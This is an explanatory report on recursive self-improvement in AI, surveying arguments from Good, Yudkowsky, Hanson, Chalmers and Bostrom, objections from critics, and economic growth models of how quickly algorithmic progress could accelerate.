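# Recursive self-improvement and how fast AI could advance beyond human ability

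## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make more capable AI systems, which then help to make still more capable ones. For most of the field's history people did all of this work, so progress depended on how fast they could think of ideas, write code and run experiments. AI systems now do part of it. Researchers disagree about how the pace will change once AI systems do AI research better than people do. If the first such system takes a year to produce a better successor, the next gain might take a month because the successor is a better researcher, or three years because the easy improvements have already been made.

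### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine "could design even better machines", an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The inference has four steps:

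1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it surpasses every person at designing machines.
3. People were good enough designers to build the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer can build a better machine.
4. That better machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats.

Good left the repetition implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes it as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

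Steps 1 and 2 are true more or less by definition. Step 3 is plausible, but it doesn't specify how much better the next machine is, and none of the steps specifies how long it takes. A chain of ever smaller gains, each harder to find than the one before, would satisfy all four steps without producing an explosion. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, argues that it may not, because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run into a bottleneck, a scarce input such as computing power or data that limits overall progress. Good also thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century, which was too early.

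Good's argument assumes a machine that beats everyone at everything, which is more than it needs. A feedback loop can begin as soon as an AI system is useful in AI research, even if it is poor at other tasks.

### Three senses of the term

Good did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised from 2001 onwards. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts current uses of the term into three groups. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A third group uses it to mean full automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses this third sense,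 defining the term as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet".

The same person can use the term in more than one sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations with their dates, quotes Clark distinguishing in the same month between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

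The first sense is so wide that almost any technology counts as improving itself. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers. The other two senses are narrower, and neither implies the other. A company could hand all of its AI research to machines and still see progress slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Progress could also speed up for years while people still made the important decisions.

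From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in a broad sense close to Ord's, to mean that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. The term applies whether people do nearly all of the remaining work or none of it, and it doesn't assume any particular speed. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means the stronger possibility that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. "Intelligence explosion" means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability, though Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

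Some writers object to using the term this broadly. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that true recursive self-improvement requires a system that understands its own workings and edits them directly, with fast feedback. This would probably be faster than one AI training another. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an improvement loop can run through a whole research system of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, without any program rewriting itself.

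The loop works only if the gains reach the right abilities. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving systems, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a system can keep getting better at its tasks while the method that improves it stays the same. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use older terms for this distinction. "Weak" self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" self-improvement raises the capacity to improve. They find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong kind. Their finding covers single systems that modify themselves, so we can infer little from it about a company whose latest model helps staff build the next one.

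### Ways to change a mind

One argument that recursive self-improvement could be fast is that software is much easier to alter than a brain. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes this difference to the fact that an AI system can be completely described by a set of files. Any sufficiently powerful computer can run those files, stop them, copy them or run an altered version.

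An AI system could improve by running faster. People cannot double the rate at which their neurons fire, but an operator can speed up a model by moving it to better chips or by spreading its work over more of them, with diminishing returns.

An AI system could run in more copies. Copying a trained model only requires transferring a file, and the copy has everything the original learned, whereas each new physicist has to learn physics from the beginning. The expense is the chips needed to run each copy. Identical copies can also combine what they learn by sharing numerical adjustments directly, while people have to explain their knowledge in words that others may misunderstand.

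An AI system could be made larger, whereas an adult cannot add working brain tissue. Developers routinely build larger networks, though a larger network usually needs a new training run and costs more to operate.

An AI system could be given more time to think. People can do this to some extent, by spending a week on a problem instead of an hour, but they eventually tire or lose track of their reasoning. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make a thousand attempts in parallel and keep the best, limited only by how much computing power someone will pay for.

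Education is a way of retraining people, but it takes years, has to be repeated for every student, and can't be undone if the course was bad. A developer who retrains a model can keep the old version, compare it with the new one, and give the better one to every user.

Tools such as writing and the computer have done more for human thought than any change to the brain. AI models can use tools too, and they take in information far faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds. Better computers would therefore help people, but they would help AI models more.

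The deepest change is a new design. Evolution redesigned the brain over very many generations, and people cannot rearrange their own. Developers can change a network's structure or how it learns, and test many variants on small models before choosing one. But they cannot yet open a trained network and edit an ability at will. Lermen gives the example of a model that identifies its working memory as too small for research but cannot work out how to enlarge it. For now, redesign relies on trial and error, which takes time and computing power.

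The comparison shows that software can be changed in many more places, but not how large a gain each change would bring. Nearly all of these changes also depend on the same supply of chips.

### How developers make and improve a model

A present-day model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Finally, developers place the model in a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and a way of acting over many steps. A model that uses a harness to pursue a task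 is called an agent.

AI can enter the process at almost any point. Ord's list of possible loops includes AI that designs better chips or chipmaking tools, AI that makes pretraining cheaper or more effective, and AI that fine-tunes its own weights or rewrites its own harness.

AI developers use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute goes into making a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly in training runs that never become a product. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that are doing research. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for experiments to finish, unless it could manage with fewer or smaller ones.

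Much of what researchers discover improves algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, efficiency has doubled. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 a developer could match its accuracy at predicting text with about one seven-hundredth of the compute, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates in their review range widely, from 1.5 times a year for pretraining small models to 10 times a year for the whole process.

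Gains in efficiency multiply the gains from better hardware and higher spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending 2.5 times and efficiency 3 times. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing that older methods would need to get the same result. Efficiency matters most for recursive self-improvement because an AI researcher can raise it with ideas alone, while more chips require factories, power stations and money.

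By late 2026, AI agents have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the new code and matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. As of June, people there were still clearly better at deciding which problems were worth working on.

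### Kinds of growth

Whether a loop "explodes" depends on the shape of its growth curve, and different curves are easy to confuse early on. Every quantity in the table below starts at 1.

| Year | Linear (add 1 each year) | Exponential (double each year) | Rising multiple (×2, then ×3, then ×4...) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
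| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. The last two columns both show faster-than-exponential growth, since the growth rate itself rises. The rising multiple stays finite in every year. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes three years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of year six. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to do this. A real system would stop following the formula before that point, and the formula is useful only until then. The hyperbolic column is no higher than the linear one in year five, so a modest level today is weak evidence against a steep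 rise later.

AI could speed up progress without changing the shape of the progress curve. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and then stays at that pace, so that the world gets a decade of progress every year.

The shape of the curve also depends on how progress is measured. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the rating scale is logarithmic, and the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. General capability has no agreed scale, so its growth could also look linear or exponential depending on the measure. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, then growing effective compute tenfold a year produces only one step a year, which is linear progress. For the steps to come faster, the self-improvement loop would have to raise the growth rate of effective compute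 or reduce the amount each step requires.

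## Arguments that a mind able to redesign itself would improve faster than humans did

Good argued that a better designer could build a still better designer, but gave no reason to think the sequence would be quick. Later writers have tried to give one. Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his on what has changed and what has stayed the same over the history of life on Earth.

### Changing what does the improving

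Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) Yudkowsky's case rests on a distinction between the things that a process improves and the process itself. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more intricate than the cycle of mutation and reproduction behind them, but cats did almost nothing to change how natural selection works. People invented calculus and computers using brains with the same parts as those of the first farmers. In both cases each product made further products easier to reach, so progress accelerated, while whatever was doing the improving hardly changed. Yudkowsky calls this unchanging part the "protected meta level". The argument is roughly this:

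1. Evolution and human culture have produced improvements at an accelerating rate, even though those improvements could barely alter evolution or the brain.
2. On the few occasions when a product did alter the process, progress was faster from then on. Yudkowsky's examples are cells, DNA and sex in evolution, and writing and science in human history.
3. An AI that fully understood its own design could alter every part of the process by which it thinks, including the part that finds improvements.
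4. So its progress over time would look completely different from anything in Earth's history.

A mind able to redesign itself might improve differently from humans without improving faster. Yudkowsky accepts that a weak AI would get nowhere trying to redesign itself, much like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Progress would be faster only if each improvement led to enough further ones.

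Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes several ways improvement can speed up. In a cascade, one improvement leads to improvements of other kinds, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. An insight makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. A cycle is a repeated step whose output becomes its next input. The example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of further splittings that each one causes, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the reactor's 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, k reached 1.0006, whereas at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. The intensity doubled every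 two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

Yudkowsky uses "recursion" for a loop in which the improver improves itself. The gains from such a loop can shrink toward zero, as in his example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. Some compilers also make the code faster. Suppose one makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more savings. If each gain leads to another one-fifth as large (a k of 0.2 in the reactor example), the total is 20% plus 4% plus 0.8% and so on, which never exceeds 25%.

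For an AI, k would vary from one improvement to the next, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky still expected that an AI would either stall or shoot far past human ability within weeks or hours, because only a narrow range of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. This step is doubtful because growth sustains itself whenever k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how far above 1 k is and on the generation time (how long each round takes). Fermi's reactor doubled its output in two minutes because each round of splitting took, on average, about a tenth of a second. With the same k and one round a year, doubling would take more than 1,100 years.

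An AI may also be unable to alter itself as thoroughly as premise 3 requires. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines above a critical size can build machines more complex than themselves, while smaller ones build only simpler machines. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system would cross once it could simulate its own workings and use the simulation to choose changes. They find that current language models have part of this ability, but find no evidence that they have all of it. But people improve models by trial and error without this ability, and an AI could do the same.

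### From one generation to the next

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning as explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

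1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again without defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, without defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone who expects a slow transition could accept all of this. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, and a lack of will. People might decide to stop or prevent others from continuing, and an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests. He thought a lack of will was the most likely reason for the sequence to stop.

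The main support for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how they do it. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't produce a more intelligent child just by doing the same thing more carefully. A more exact simulation of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the brain either, though it might run faster. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to be extendible, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, and developers have extended it in both ways, so the second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

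The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 22%.

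This arithmetic assumes that intelligence is a measurable quantity. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. He responds by replacing intelligence with a more specific ability. If a system that is better at programming can create systems that are better still, programming ability could explode whether or not "intelligence" is a single thing. The effect on science or medicine would depend on how closely ability in those fields is linked to programming ability.

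### Effort against difficulty

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of gain in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. If optimization power triples while recalcitrance doubles, the system improves one and a half times as fast, and if both triple, the pace stays the same.

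Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system, to jump around a point he called the crossover, when the system begins to do most of the work of improving itself. Before then, the effort comes mainly from people. A company can hire more of them, but raising and training a researcher takes decades, and the hundredth-best candidate is usually worse than the best. After the crossover, every gain in the system's ability increases the effort that goes into the next gain. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might also be low for a while, for example if the system could absorb a large store of existing knowledge or spread onto computers that people had already built.

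More effort could come from any of the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. The difference matters for the objections below, because a fast mind still has to wait for its experiments and a large collective needs work that it can divide up, while a smarter mind might see that an experiment was unnecessary.

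The formula alone doesn't predict anything, because some value of recalcitrance will fit any observed rate of progress. The prediction comes from Bostrom's expectation that effort will rise faster than recalcitrance. This is a version of the proportionality thesis that counts the number and speed of AI workers as well as their intelligence.

### Progress as the work of a whole society

Hanson's objection starts with an imaginary company, UberTool, that privately uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the economy. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software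 would have saved the team. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that the mouse didn't help enough with designing the next mouse. Unaided human brains still did most of the design work, so k was well below 1. The result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a thought experiment to find out how strongly computers already speed up their own improvement. In it, engineers at the chipmaker Intel either have to work with computers from 1998 or receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that reveal nothing about how to make them. Yudkowsky didn't know how much either change would slow down or speed up the development of the next generation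 of chips, but the question is a good one because it separates the effect of better tools from everything else that drives progress.

Hanson also disputed the history. If changes to the improving process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson thought the three increases were similar in size. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write, and he credited industry more to networks of specialists than to scientific thinking. Yudkowsky answered that farming mattered because it later led to cities, specialisation and writing. This answer makes the theory hard to test, even if it is true, because almost any invention eventually leads to some change in how people think.

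Hanson also expected fast progress. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's extrapolation from past growth had the economy doubling every month after the next great innovation, whereas today it takes decades. They disagreed more about whether a single small project could leave everyone else behind. Needing thousands of small insights is a serious difficulty for one machine working alone, but much less of one for a company that can run many thousands of copies of a model and learn from millions of users.

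In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so an engineer couldn't increase it just by improving the brain. A child who grows up without human company doesn't become a scientist, and most people with extremely high IQ scores don't make great discoveries. No individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Chollet argued that if such a mind is ever designed, it will be the work of civilisation as a whole, which has been improving its own tools for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion.

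Chollet is right that a brain without a culture achieves little, but the brain also limits what a culture can give it. "Try telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment," Yudkowsky had written in the earlier debate, "and see how far you get." An AI also wouldn't have to start without a culture, since developers train models on much of what people have written. Chollet's objection still applies to knowledge that nobody has yet, which a model would have to gain through observation and experiment, and that may be slow.

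### Diminishing returns

Another worry is that the gains from self-improvement will shrink. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume extraordinary growth over a long period, and that defenders of these predictions, including Chalmers and Bostrom, have not supported this assumption well enough. One reason he gives for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a field may need more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

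The support for proportionality is thin. Chalmers points out that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person enabled Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. But Turing is one exceptional case, and he built on a good deal of recent mathematics. We can't tell from his example whether another step of the same size, taken from his level, would achieve as much. Yudkowsky's evidence is that each further improvement in our ancestors' brains did not take exponentially longer to evolve. This is only suggestive, because evolution and engineering produce improvements in such different ways.

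Yet rising difficulty alone doesn't show that progress will be slow. Ideas have become harder to find while the number of researchers grew but their brains stayed the same. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose without the feedback that AI would add to optimization power. If problems become twice as hard while the AI working on them becomes three times as productive, progress speeds up, but if they become four times as hard, it slows down.

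Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a very long run of doublings, but AI wouldn't need a run that long to far surpass human ability. Chalmers notes that proportionality would only have to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

### Speed, copies and experiments

Jacky Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that running AI researchers faster would help an AI company's research much more than running a larger number of them. Routine work such as screening compounds or running standard tests is easy to divide among many researchers, but each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. A thousand extra researchers can't start on the tenth step while the ninth is unfinished.

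Liang borrows a formula from computing, Amdahl's law. If workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest has to happen in order, then N workers finish the job this many times faster than one:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Liang supposes that 90% of scientific work is routine. Ten workers are then 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. This fits the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. Faster thinking is not subject to this limit, because it also shortens the part of the work that cannot be divided among workers. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year's worth of reasoning in under four days. Liang's argument therefore allows a takeoff that is fast in calendar time, provided that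 the AI thinks faster than people and does not just run in many copies.

Chalmers describes how faster computers alone could greatly accelerate progress. If designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Speed would then grow hyperbolically until it reached physical limits, which might allow a great deal of acceleration first.

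The weak point in Liang's argument is the claim that insight is serial. The 10% is an assumption, and the rest of the model concerns how much human effort it takes to direct AI agents. Even if breakthroughs do have to come in order, extra copies could shorten the wait for each one. Researchers seldom know which of fifty ideas will work, and fifty copies can try them all at once. Liang also concluded in March 2026 that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier", which is hard to reconcile with the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that AI agents found later that year. Liang acknowledges that an AI would undermine the model if it kept learning in the middle of a task, as people do, or could explore new ideas and check them without human help.

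Thinking faster or running more copies would not help an AI if every copy had to wait for the result of an experiment. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this point to argue against Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, which would last "minutes, hours, or days". In Luuk's simulations, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis and tests it. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the chance that a test leads to progress is β + (1 − β)r.

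If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, an agent whose β is 0.9 makes progress about eight times as fast as one whose β is 0.1. If half of them are good, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing at random works well enough. It can never be more than nine times as fast, which is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. The length of each test mattered far more in the simulations. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

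The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the simulation, a smarter agent only chooses better hypotheses. It can't invent a more efficient test, run several tests at once, or work out an answer from data it already has, all of which good human scientists do. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weakest in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, and its delays come mainly from waiting for computing power.

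### Which premises are matters of fact

Much of this dispute can be tested empirically. We can check, one field at a time, whether machine learning can take AI past the best people. We can also measure whether ideas are getting harder to find faster than researchers are becoming more productive, and some of the data is available from the history of AI research.

Companies could test the proportionality thesis by comparing successive models. If each new model speeds up AI research by more than the last one did, with the same staff and chips, the thesis is holding so far. They could also run Yudkowsky's Intel experiment on themselves by giving some teams only last year's models for a few months and measuring how much those teams slow down.

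Liang's claim about copies and speed is testable too. An experimenter could give the same research problem to one agent for a hundred hours and to a hundred agents for one hour each, and see which gets further. Research groups could also record how much time they spend thinking and how much they spend waiting for results, to measure the bottleneck Luuk describes.

Other premises are harder to check in advance. Proportionality might hold for the next few generations but fail far above human ability, and nobody can collect data at that level until such systems exist. The defeaters that Chalmers thought most likely depend on what people, and perhaps AI systems, decide to do. Since intelligence has no agreed scale, it is safer to ask about particular abilities, especially the ability to do AI research.

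## Growth models: when improvement feeds on itself

Economists have studied for decades whether growing research effort can keep up with the rising difficulty of research, because long-run economic growth depends on it. In their models, the outcome for AI depends on a few quantities that researchers can try to measure, though the models alone don't settle what that outcome will be.

### The standard model

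Most recent models of recursive self-improvement build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of new ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of new ideas is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

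The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). So if the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, growth of 40% a year falls to 20% after one doubling. If β is 0.5, it falls to about 28%.

For any β above zero, a fixed group of researchers makes progress at a declining percentage rate. According to Ord, Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

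AI could supply them much faster. Suppose a company sets aside a fixed amount of compute, C, to run AI researchers. If a new method halves the compute that each one needs, the company can run twice as many. Research labour is then compute times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of new ideas = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C don't change, δ × C^λ is a single constant, k. If we write p for the exponent, the model becomes

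rate of new ideas = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Efficiency grows exponentially if p is 1, more slowly if p is below 1, and hyperbolically if p is above 1. p is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which slows growth by a factor of 2^β.

Equivalently, progress speeds up if the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can estimate it from the years when people did all the work. If research effort doubled every year and efficiency doubled 1.2 times a year, r was 1.2. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. With an r of 1.2, the larger workforce more than makes up for the extra effort needed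 for the next doubling.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with imaginary AIs that each write one paper a month. At first there is one AI, and doubling efficiency takes two papers, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers needed rises only from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up.

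Here p always means the exponent and r the return to research, but Ord writes r for the exponent, and other papers use p for something else.

### How much faster is "faster than exponential"?

Under this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, because A has to rise twice as far but rises 2^p times as fast. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by 1,024, if λ is 0.6.

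| β | r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 | 4.7 |

Growth changes only gradually as r rises past 1. With an r of 1.2, ten doublings take only a quarter less time than they would under plain exponential growth. The value of r alone doesn't determine how quickly doubling times shorten. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, r would still be 2, but each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, instead of 81%.

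The initial speed can matter more than either exponent. Suppose automating research cuts the first doubling to one month, but β is 1. Progress slows from the first month, yet ten doublings take just under four years, compared with five years for steady exponential growth that doubles every six months. In a similar example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think may be roughly as fast as AI advances now from better software and more hardware together.

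The model also assumes that progress depends on a fixed power of A, which need not be true. Ord imagines that A is the number of AI researchers and that each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Progress is then proportional to A × log A. The growth rate rises forever, but A never becomes infinite in finite time.

### When thinking is only part of research

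The standard model treats research as pure labour, but AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include both inputs:

research effort = labour^α × experiment compute^(1−α)

If experiment compute is fixed, r becomes λα/β. In the row of the table where r is 1.2, an α (alpha) of 0.5 lowers r to 0.6, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. The drop is smaller if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as they have in the past. If each doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, r would return to 1.2.

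In this formula, extra labour always helps to some extent. With an α of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour produces ten times as much research effort, even with no additional chips. But a lack of chips could limit research much more than this. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes a value of 1. If the value is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, where a second driver is no use without a second taxi.

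Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity for AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour is a good substitute for compute, so a shortage of chips might not stop an acceleration. Their alternative model, which assumes that experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, gives an elasticity of about zero. Both estimates are uncertain because they had little data on what companies spend on compute and wages. Which model is more accurate depends largely on whether results from small experiments carry over to the largest AI systems.

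### Loops with several links

Cunningham and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement without assuming that the exponents stay the same. They do this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In Jones's equation, for example, λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to labour.

In the main loop of their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficient algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.8%, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

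Existing algorithms also affect research directly, because researchers build on them. If this effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1, so here progress would slow unless human labour or compute kept growing. If better AI agents raised the 0.8 to 1.2, the total would be 1.1. The standard model is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ, so the total is p.

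The elasticities multiply, so a low value for any one of them weakens the whole feedback loop. More capable AI would add little to research if people still had to choose every project and did so slowly. A shortage of good training data could stop better algorithms from producing more capable models.

A fixed supply of training compute could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements bring larger gains in larger training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

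capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and any improvement beyond 100 does nothing until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they had.

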